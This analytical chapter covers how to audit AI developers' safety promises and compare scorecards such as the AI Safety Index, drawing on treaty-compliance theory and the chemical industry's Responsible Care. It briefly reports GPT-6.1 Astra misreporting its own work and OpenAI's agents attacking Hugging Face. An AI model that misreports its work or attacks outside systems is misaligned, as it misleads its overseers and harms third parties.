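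In April 2026, for example, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its hacking abilities, according to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*. It gave selected technology companies access so that they could strengthen their defences first. This cost Anthropic sales to everyone else, but it also brought months of publicity for its most capable model and closer ties with some of the world's largest technology companies. To judge how costly the restriction was, an analyst would need to know what the selected companies paid and how many other customers Anthropic had the computing capacity to serve.

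When OpenAI announced in October that it had resumed training, it disclosed that its agents had found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. The disclosure had a similar double effect, helping the people who rely on Brotli and showing how good the agents were at finding flaws.

The content of a warning helps analysts distinguish caution from advertising. A claim that a model can break into almost any system may attract governments and security companies. OpenAI's admission that GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its own work is a much worse advertisement, because competitors could use it in their own sales pitches.

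## Checking promises against conduct

Once a promise falls due, an analyst can compare what the developer did with what it said it would do, but few promises in AI are precise enough to check as they stand. Almost any company could claim to have kept a promise of "responsible development", for example, so the analyst first has to break the promise into specific claims that could be true or false.

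### The steps of a compliance audit

1. Split the commitment into clauses that each require one thing.
2. Before looking at any evidence, write down what would show that the developer kept each clause and what would show that it broke it.
3. Set a cut-off date, and ignore anything the developer did or published later.
4. Code each clause as met, broken or unknown.
5. Have a second coder repeat the work without seeing the first coder's answers, and report how often the two agreed.
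6. Report the unknowns separately from the failures.

A developer's reported compliance rate depends on how the auditor treats promises whose outcomes are unknown. Suppose a developer made ten promises, and public evidence shows that it kept five and broke two. Nothing is known about the other three, so its actual compliance rate is between 50 and 80 percent. An auditor who counts unknowns as failures would report 50 percent, and one who leaves them out would report 71 percent.

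### A Seoul clause applied to OpenAI and Z.ai

Developers who signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They also promised to assess whether their models had crossed these thresholds and to consult trusted outsiders about them. By the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, they were to publish a safety framework showing how they had done this.

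| Part of the promise | Evidence that would count | OpenAI | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by 10 February 2025 | A dated document on the company's website | Met | Broken |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Thresholds in any company document | Met | Unknown |
| Assess models against the thresholds | Results for major models | Met | Unknown |
| Take outside advice on the thresholds | Names of the people or bodies consulted | Unknown | Unknown |

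OpenAI published a framework in December 2023 that sorted risks into four levels and ruled out deploying a model that stayed above "medium" after safeguards. In 2024 it published ratings on this scale for GPT-4o and o1. Z.ai was one of three Chinese signatories, none of which had published a framework by November 2025. Failing to publish one breaks the first part of the promise, but it doesn't show whether Z.ai has unpublished thresholds.

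OpenAI's compliance with the clause is therefore between 75 and 100 percent, and Z.ai's is between 0 and 75 percent. Most analysts will suspect that Z.ai did much less, because a company that had thresholds would have little reason to hide them. This is reasonable, but the audit should label it as an inference.

A second coder might disagree about the first row. OpenAI called its framework a "beta" version, while xAI published only a draft in February 2025 and didn't publish a final version until that August. A coder who accepts the beta and rejects the draft needs a better reason than the label, such as evidence that OpenAI was already applying its framework and xAI wasn't.

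### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) audits the promises that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The sample includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but not xAI or any Chinese developer, because none of them had signed.

Wang and colleagues took 30 yes-or-no indicators from the text of the eight commitments. For example, the commitment on the security of model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, became three indicators: secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. A company got a point if something it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it met the indicator, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team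 then settled their disagreements.

The two coders agreed in 363 cases, or 75.6 percent. This is less impressive than it sounds, because coders who guessed would also agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each coder awarded points in 53 percent of cases, which is the share in the final scores, the agreement expected by chance is 50.2 percent, and

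kappa = (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

Researchers usually call this moderate agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording, such as a promise to "protect children".

The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77, Microsoft with 73, and Amazon and Meta with 67 each. IBM scored 53 percent, Nvidia and Salesforce 50, and Apple came last with 13.

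| Commitment | Average of 16 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and origin of content | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Information sharing | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find flaws) | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
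| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Security of model weights | 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |

The average score for watermarking is high partly because half of the companies make no audio or image models, and most of these received full marks by default. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84 percent.

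The figure for weight security is also uncertain, because the study's abstract gives an average of 17 percent and its results section gives 22.9 percent. The whole gap comes from Palantir, which scores zero in one place and 100 percent in another. The difference is worth three points, enough to raise Palantir's total from 37 to 47 percent.

Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They argue that this is fair because each company can raise its score by publishing more. But only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company that protects its model weights well but doesn't publish how gets a zero, the same score as a company that leaves them unprotected. Scores can also be too high. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its work with two charities, even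 though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The scores therefore measure documented compliance, and a large company with many policy staff can document more. This may help explain why the six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Members may behave better, or membership may help them improve, but the study can't separate these explanations from differences in how much companies document.

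### Seoul, Brussels and California

Checks on later commitments have mostly covered whether a document exists. By November 2025, nine months after the Seoul deadline, eight of the 20 signatories had published no safety framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. That is 60 percent compliance with one of the easiest clauses to meet. Some of the eight may have had little time to comply. The original list had 16 companies, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others were added on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

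A late disclosure is harder to code than a missing one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google had called the first release experimental, so whether it broke them depends on whether an experimental public release counts as a deployment. An auditor should settle this in the second step, before knowing which company will benefit.

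The EU's Code of Practice gives outsiders less to check. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, and must publish summaries only where these would help to assess or reduce serious risks. Meta publicly refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but these refusals don't show that either company broke a commitment. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, so the lack of fines before that date is not evidence of compliance.

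SB 53 in California is more precise. McGuireWoods (2025) and National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) list its main duties for large developers, which differ greatly in how easily an outsider can check them:

| Duty | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Whether it is on the website |
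| Review the framework every year | Little, because a review may change nothing |
| Publish and explain important changes within 30 days | The new text, but not always the day the company adopted it |
| Publish a report when deploying a new model | Whether the report came out on time |
| Send the state an assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Nothing, because the assessment goes to the state |
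| Follow the framework | Only what the company discloses or someone leaks |

The state's own anonymised reports don't begin until January 2027, according to Kilpatrick (2025). Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the law as vague on accountability, mainly because it doesn't require independent audits, which the vetoed SB 1047 would have required. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside auditors secure access to information that companies don't publish, which could resolve many questions that analysts can't currently answer.

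In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model the company treated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for such a model, in case it acted against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute was about the meaning of a clause in the framework. Better evidence about the safeguards would not have resolved it, since both sides agreed that OpenAI had not treated them as required for this model.

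### What high compliance can mean

Political scientists have long disagreed about how to interpret high compliance with treaties, and the same question would arise if an audit found that AI developers had kept nearly all of their promises. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states tend to comply. They argue that states negotiate treaties to fit their interests, and that officials then follow the rules by routine because recalculating every decision would take too much effort. An official who wants to break a rule openly also has to persuade colleagues who would rather follow it.

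What political scientists call the managerial view treats a treaty breach as a problem to manage. On this view, most breaches are not deliberate. They happen because a treaty is unclear, a government lacks the money or skill to carry it out, or circumstances change in ways the government can't control. The remedies are clearer rules, practical help and more openness, with little use of punishment.

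Parts of it fit AI companies well. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement between Wang's coders, and presumably causes some between companies too. Inflection signed the White House commitments in July 2023 and lost most of its staff to Microsoft the next year. Its score of 37 percent, the lowest among the first seven signatories, may be due more to that loss than to any decision to break its commitments.

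Chayes and Chayes doubt that anyone could measure how often states comply with their obligations, and they don't claim to have done so. They ask how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. A simple count would give Iraq a compliance rate of 60 percent. The same problem arises with a developer that keeps nine minor promises but breaks its promise not to release a dangerous model.

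Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is usually high but dispute what this shows. They imagine a school board member who counts the mistakes at school concerts. Orchestras in her district, which has cut rehearsals, make no more mistakes than those in a district that hasn't, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. States also choose which treaties to negotiate, and they seldom spend years on one they expect to break. This is a selection effect, because the treaties that exist are not a random sample of those states could have signed.

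Analysts ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level. Most cuts in the gases that damage the ozone layer came before countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. States had little to gain by breaking such terms, so compliance needed little enforcement.

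Treaties that require bigger changes need stronger penalties. In a model by Downs and colleagues, two countries would each charge a tariff of 100 percent without a treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent survives if a cheater faces two periods of retaliation. As the cuts get larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, and even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. By the same reasoning, fear of bad press might get a developer to publish a document but not to stop a profitable training run.

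The treaties that removed medium-range missiles from Europe and cut strategic nuclear arsenals fit this argument poorly, because they were deep but had no special provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet Union was changing so much that its earlier conduct is a bad guide to what it would have done without the treaties. This may be true, but an analyst who can revise the baseline whenever a case doesn't fit could protect the theory from any evidence.

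The difference between compliance and depth is easy to see with two promises of ten clauses each:

| | Promise A | Promise B |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses the developer would have met anyway | 9 | 1 |
| Clauses it meets after promising | 9 | 5 |
| Compliance rate | 90% | 50% |
| Clauses it meets because of the promise | 0 | 4 |

In an audit, the developer would score well on promise A and badly on promise B, although only promise B changed anything. The White House commitments contain both kinds of promise. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since customers want to know. None met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology, and doing so brings in few customers.

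A promise can also be deep and still too weak for its purpose. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the International Whaling Convention kept to their quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The closest evidence about companies comes from *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), in which King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, a programme that the main American chemical trade association started in 1989. Public trust in the industry had collapsed, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing pollution but did not specify by how much. Companies assessed their own progress, no outsider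 had to verify it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox could measure results using data that the law required from members and non-members alike. Auditors of AI companies lack such data. Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The study covers 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

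The comparison had three parts:

1. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the least toxic.
2. They estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release, and compared this with what it did release.
3. They tested whether members improved faster than non-members from year to year, allowing for factors such as company size and earlier pollution.

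Companies that polluted more than others in their branch were more likely to be members of the programme. After joining, they did not improve faster than non-members, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real difference. The study is good evidence that the programme did not speed up improvement, and weaker evidence that it slowed improvement down.

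King and Lenox suggest that some companies joined for protection, because membership made a dirty company look like a clean one and reduced the outside pressure on it to improve. An AI developer could use a safety pledge in the same way, although developers that already perform better may be more likely to join. Among the White House signatories, the companies that joined first had the highest scores.

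King and Lenox acknowledge weaknesses in their study. Their models explain little of the variation between companies, and members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. The codes also covered worker safety and emergencies, where members may have done better. Total toxic emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the period, and companies outside the programme began to improve faster after it started. The programme may have contributed to that improvement by drawing attention to companies that hadn't joined, in which case comparing the two groups understates its effect.

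In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said that the association had replaced Responsible Care's old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that self-regulation works better when regulators or campaigners can pressure members and outsiders check compliance. Citing a federal report, he says the research helped improve Responsible Care.

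### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Like an analyst applying Dahl's test, an auditor has to work out what the developer would have done without the promise. Downs and colleagues offer two rough estimates. One is the developer's conduct on the day it signed, and the other is a continuation of the trend from the years before. If a company tested models for two weeks in 2022, three weeks in 2023 and four weeks in 2024, then promised five weeks for 2025 and kept its word, the promise added one week by the first estimate and nothing by the second, because testing was already growing by a week each year.

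The dates of safety frameworks show how much it matters to estimate what a developer would have done without a promise. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that the Seoul commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The promise to publish a framework changed little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had published theirs in 2023. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025, within days of the Paris deadline. That timing is hard to explain without the promise, although they might have published something later anyway. Publishing a framework is also a much smaller change than delaying a model because of one.

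A third method compares signatories with similar companies that didn't sign. Suppose the share of signatories that pay outsiders to report flaws rises from 30 to 60 percent, while the share among non-signatories rises from 20 to 40 percent. The estimated effect of the promise is

(60 − 30) − (40 − 20) = 10 percentage points

This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if companies signed because they were already planning to improve. AI also has few suitable companies for comparison, since nearly all of the largest American developers signed the White House commitments, and those that didn't may have copied those that did.

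Auditors can avoid some of these problems by comparing practices within one company. If a developer promised outside tests for biological risks but not for cyber risks, and only the biological tests increased, the promise probably had an effect. Budgets and plans from before the promise are better evidence because they would show whether managers had already approved the work, but an auditor usually needs the company's permission or a court order to see them.

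Each of these estimates can be wrong if a company acts in anticipation of a promise. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. Measured from the day of signing, the promise to publish had no effect, but it may have led to the framework if the company published then because it knew what it would sign the following week.

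## Using company safety scorecards

A scorecard rates several developers on the same indicators, so readers can compare them without auditing every promise. The best-known one is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 index gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, and ranked Mistral last with an F.

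### From evidence to a score

The index rates nine companies on 37 indicators, which fall into six domains. The institute produced the scores in five steps:

1. It chose companies with highly ranked models, and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia.
2. Its staff collected public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June 2026, and sent each company a survey of 35 questions.
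3. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew well.
4. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain.
5. It averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Score |
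|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 |
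| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 |

"Existential safety" means preparation for AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities, including plans for keeping them under control. Each domain counts for a sixth of the final score, however many indicators it contains, so the four governance indicators together count as much as the ten on information sharing.

Each reviewer decided how much each indicator mattered within a domain. This lets experts give little weight to trivial indicators, but it can also lead them to treat companies unevenly. For example, military use of AI was a new indicator in this edition, and the reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic, although xAI had committed to supplying the military "without ideological constraints". The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how often the reviewers agreed, but they can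 for the study of the White House commitments.

### How a fall of 0.03 changed OpenAI's letter

All nine letter grades in the index are consistent with rounding down, as are the eight in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). On the institute's scale, a B- is worth 2.7, a C+ 2.3, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and a D- 0.7. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below a C+, and got a C. xAI scored 0.65, just below a D-, and got an F.

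| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Published letter | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | — | 0.33 | F | F |

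Rounding to the nearest letter would raise six of the nine grades and leave only Mistral with an F. It would also give Anthropic a B-, so the widely reported finding that no company did better than a C+ depends on how the grades were rounded. The institute seems to have been unsure about OpenAI, because its report lists the company's grade as a C in the table and a C+ in the text.

OpenAI lost the C+ it had in the winter edition when its score fell by 0.03. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, but its letter grade stayed the same. Suppose four reviewers grade each domain. If one reviewer lowers one grade from C+ to C, the domain score falls by 0.3 / 4 = 0.075, and the overall score falls by 0.075 / 6 = 0.0125. Three such changes would lower the overall score by 0.0375, which is more than OpenAI's score fell.

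Those changes may not reflect anything OpenAI did. Since the winter edition, two reviewers had left and one had joined, and the institute had added two indicators to the domain on current harms. Analysts should therefore treat OpenAI's score as unchanged. The scores for xAI and DeepSeek fell by more than 0.5, which is much too large a drop for the new panel and indicators to explain.

The letters for the domains also appear to be rounded down, so they only approximate the scores behind them. OpenAI's six letters average

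(2.3 + 2.0 + 2.3 + 1.3 + 2.0 + 2.7) / 6 = 2.10

which is well below its published 2.28. An F can hide even more, because it covers everything from 0 up to 0.7. Mistral's score of 0.33 means that its six domain scores add up to 1.98. Its D- for information sharing can account for at most 1.0 of that, so the five domains it failed must supply the rest, and some reviewers must have given it passing grades in them.

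### Removing one domain

Readers may think that a domain doesn't belong in the index, as some do with existential safety, which they consider too speculative to grade. An analyst can check how much a domain matters by recalculating a company's overall score without it. This means multiplying the overall score by six, subtracting the range of values that the company's letter grade in that domain could stand for, and dividing by five.

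The top four companies stay in the same order whichever domain the analyst removes. The order below them is less secure. Without current harms, the scores would be:

- xAI: between 0.64 and 0.78
- Z.ai: between 0.66 and 0.72
- Alibaba: between 0.64 and 0.70

xAI, which came seventh, could therefore be anywhere from fifth to seventh. It did badly on current harms because of reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of real people, including minors. Few analysts would want to ignore that, but a reader who cares mainly about catastrophic risk from future systems should know that xAI's place below the two Chinese companies may depend on it.

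### Disclosure bias

A scorecard has a disclosure bias if companies that publish more get better grades than equally careful companies that publish less. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, though their effect is limited because all domains are weighted equally. The larger problem is that most of the evidence in the other domains also comes from the companies. For instance, the grades for safety frameworks depend mostly on published documents, and four of the nine companies have published no framework.

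One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's survey. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators on information sharing equally, an A instead of an F on this one would add 4/60, or about 0.07, to a company's overall score, enough to raise xAI from an F to a D-. Reviewers may have weighted the survey differently, and companies' answers also supplied evidence for other indicators.

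Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai answered the survey for both editions. Meta answered only for the summer edition, and its score rose by 0.22, while xAI answered only for the winter edition, and its score fell by 0.52. Disclosure bias would produce this pattern, but both companies also changed in other ways. Meta published a more detailed safety framework, and xAI had the scandal over Grok's images.

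Disclosure can also hurt a company. OpenAI was the only one to explain how outside testing fitted with its internal use of new models, and it admitted that broad internal use began before the testing finished. Reviewers criticised it for this, although other developers may do the same or worse. The companies that disclosed least about whistleblowing were harder to grade. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation.

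Another indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it. The institute organised the letter, so this indicator partly measures agreement with the institute's own policy position. A developer could oppose a ban and still test its models carefully. Z.ai's chief executive signed, but the company got only a D for information sharing. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed, but none of those companies' leaders did.

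The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It can't assess how well companies protect their model weights, and it has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also considers its safety benchmarks a minimum, because they miss harms such as psychosis linked to chatbots. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in production.

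The evidence also stops before the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's models in June and before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the grades can't reflect how either company responded. Newer models have since overtaken the ones graded, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

### Chinese law and open models

American developers publish many voluntary commitments, while Chinese developers operate under more binding rules and official standards. The institute therefore gave reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese laws, standards and drafts to read alongside the evidence. The summary included, for example, the requirement that providers remove unlawful content their models generate and report it to the authorities. Penalties under the national laws include fines of up to 5 percent of turnover.

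This makes the comparison fairer, but it also makes grades harder to interpret. The institute writes that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than independent leadership on safety. A government choosing a supplier may not care why the supplier takes precautions, but an analyst who wants to know how a company would behave without the law should give it less credit for precautions the law requires. The same now applies to American developers under California's SB 53.

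Mistral raised a different objection. According to Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, the company says the index was designed for closed models and penalises open-weight ones, which users can download and modify. Mistral argues that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models and can build in the controls they need. It also says it complies with the EU's AI Act.

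The objection has some force. One indicator measures whether a company prevents users from disabling a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once they have downloaded the model. But with equal weighting, an A instead of an F on that indicator would raise Mistral's score by only about 0.07, to 0.40, which is still below DeepSeek's.

Most of the other indicators don't depend on whether a model is open. Mistral could publish a whistleblowing policy or the safety framework it promised in the Seoul commitments without changing how it releases models. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also release open-weight models, and all three ranked higher. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said it had contacted Mistral many times and the company had not even answered the survey.

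### Who awards the grades

The Future of Life Institute wants the companies it grades to face stricter regulation, and in early 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. One of its indicators concerns how companies engage with such regulation, so a company that lobbies against laws the institute supports can expect a lower grade. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the institute began in 2014 and that Elon Musk was an early supporter. His company xAI nevertheless received an F. The institute's largest gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

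Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that several reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. These concerns may make the panel grade more strictly than other experts would, especially on existential safety, where no company got more than a D+. They are less likely to explain why one company scored higher than another. Readers who distrust the panel can still use the index, because the institute publishes the evidence the reviewers saw.

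### Other scorecards

| Scorecard | Who runs it | What it assesses | Latest update |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Policies, tests, incidents, governance and public positions | July 2026 |
| SaferAI's ratings | SaferAI, a French nonprofit | Commitments in published safety frameworks | July 2026 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | A research centre at Stanford University | What companies disclose about their models | December 2025 |
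| AI Lab Watch | The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman | Efforts to avert catastrophic risks | September 2025 |

SaferAI looks at fewer things than the institute but in more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0 percent means that a framework doesn't mention a practice, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

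Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51 percent, almost three times the median, if it copied the best practice that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. This helps analysts judge excuses, because a company can't easily call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it. The gap was largest for governance, where the median was 20 percent and the best practices would earn 75 percent. Seven of the companies scored zero on internal audit.

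Their method has an advantage over the institute's because they published a score, quotations from the framework and their reasons for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. A reader who disagrees with a score can therefore find the exact point of disagreement. But they assessed written commitments, which a company may not follow. They also focused more on whether a commitment was present than on how good it was.

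The Transparency Index measures only what companies disclose. In its December 2025 edition, Stanford's researchers scored companies on 100 indicators, covering matters such as training data, computing and how people use the models. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave Mistral zero on one indicator because the company had not named the software it uses to collect training data from the web or explained how website owners can opt out. A company could earn that point by disclosing its procedure, even if website owners hated it.

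IBM came first in that edition with 95 points out of 100, while xAI got 14. IBM doesn't build frontier models and isn't in the AI Safety Index. Among the companies in both indexes, Anthropic led with 46 points, followed by Google with 41 and OpenAI with 35.

All the rankings put Anthropic ahead of the other frontier developers and place xAI low, but they differ on the companies in between. The Transparency Index puts Google above OpenAI, and the AI Safety Index reverses that order. In SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, 22 percent to 20. SaferAI's founder explained that Google did some good safety research but made few firm commitments, and research does not count toward the ratings, which measure commitments.

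The rankings aren't independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence. The institute also used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research and two of Stanford's safety benchmarks. All the scorecards rely heavily on what companies publish, so they may all favour those that disclose more. Agreement between a scorecard and evidence that companies don't control, such as court records or unannounced inspections, would be more convincing.

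### Power and cooperation

A safety grade is a poor guide to a developer's power. None of the 37 indicators measures computing capacity, revenue or the number of people who depend on a company. For example, xAI got an F, but Anthropic and Google both rent computing capacity from its parent company, SpaceX. The indicator on regulation covers the positions companies take, but not whether they changed any legislator's vote.

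The institute says its domain on current harms doesn't capture concentration of power. This omission matters for Mistral's objection, because the company told Axios that open models are a check on a few companies deciding what is safe for everyone else. Mistral may be right about that and still manage its own risks badly. To test that claim, an analyst would need a separate measure of how many developers and customers can do without the leading companies.

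The index contains some evidence on cooperation, but not enough to compare companies. It describes the information-sharing agreement between members of the Frontier Model Forum in the same words for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the Forum hasn't disclosed how much each company shared.

Grades also can't show whether a developer would slow down if its rivals did, because reviewers assess each company separately. A developer that would slow down with its rivals and one that would race regardless could publish the same policies and get the same grade. The panel criticised developers for making their pledges to pause depend on what competitors do, but such a pledge could be a sincere offer to cooperate in an assurance game, where each developer prefers to slow down if the others do too.

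## Telling whether a developer follows a norm or its interest

Five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index have published similar safety frameworks, but this doesn't prove that they share a norm. Each may have published one because customers wanted it, a law required it or its rivals had one. Knowing the reason helps predict when a company will stop following its framework. A company will keep testing its models at some loss if it thinks developers ought to test, but not if it tests only for profit.

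### How norms spread and why organisations become alike

In a 1998 article, the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described three stages in the life of a norm. In the first stage, emergence, campaigners try to persuade influential actors to accept a new standard. One of the article's examples is Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman who saw the wounded abandoned after a battle in 1859 and campaigned for rules to protect them. In the second stage, the cascade, other actors adopt the norm quickly because they want to look respectable. Among states, a cascade rarely begins before about a third have accepted the norm. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and rarely argue about it.

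The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked in 1983 why organisations in the same field become so similar, even when this doesn't make them more efficient. They identified three causes. The first is coercion, in which a government or a powerful customer presses organisations to adopt a practice. The second is imitation, in which organisations that are unsure what to do copy one that seems successful. The third is professional training, because people with the same education move between the same employers and bring the same ideas about how to do the job.

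A practice that spreads quickly could be a norm in its cascade stage or plain imitation. A company that holds out meets disapproval in a cascade, but not when companies are only copying one another.

### Four tests

These theories suggest four questions:

1. Does the company comply when compliance is costly?
2. Does it justify its departures?
3. Do others criticise or punish breaches?
4. Does the practice survive a change of leadership or market position?

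In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled on American support for rebels in Nicaragua. It held that a state confirms a rule, rather than weakening it, if it breaks the rule but defends itself by citing an exception within it. By analogy, a company that drops a practice without explanation probably never regarded it as an obligation.

| Test | If it follows a norm | If the practice pays | If a law requires it | If it copies rivals |
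|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Complies despite some loss | Stops | Complies while the penalty is large enough | Does what rivals do |
| Justification | Explains or hides a breach | Sees no need to explain | Argues that the law doesn't apply | Points to its rivals |
| Reaction of others | Criticism, perhaps from peers too | Indifference | Action by a regulator | Little, or others follow |
| New leader or market position | Continues | Continues only if it still pays | Continues while the law does | Changes when rivals change |

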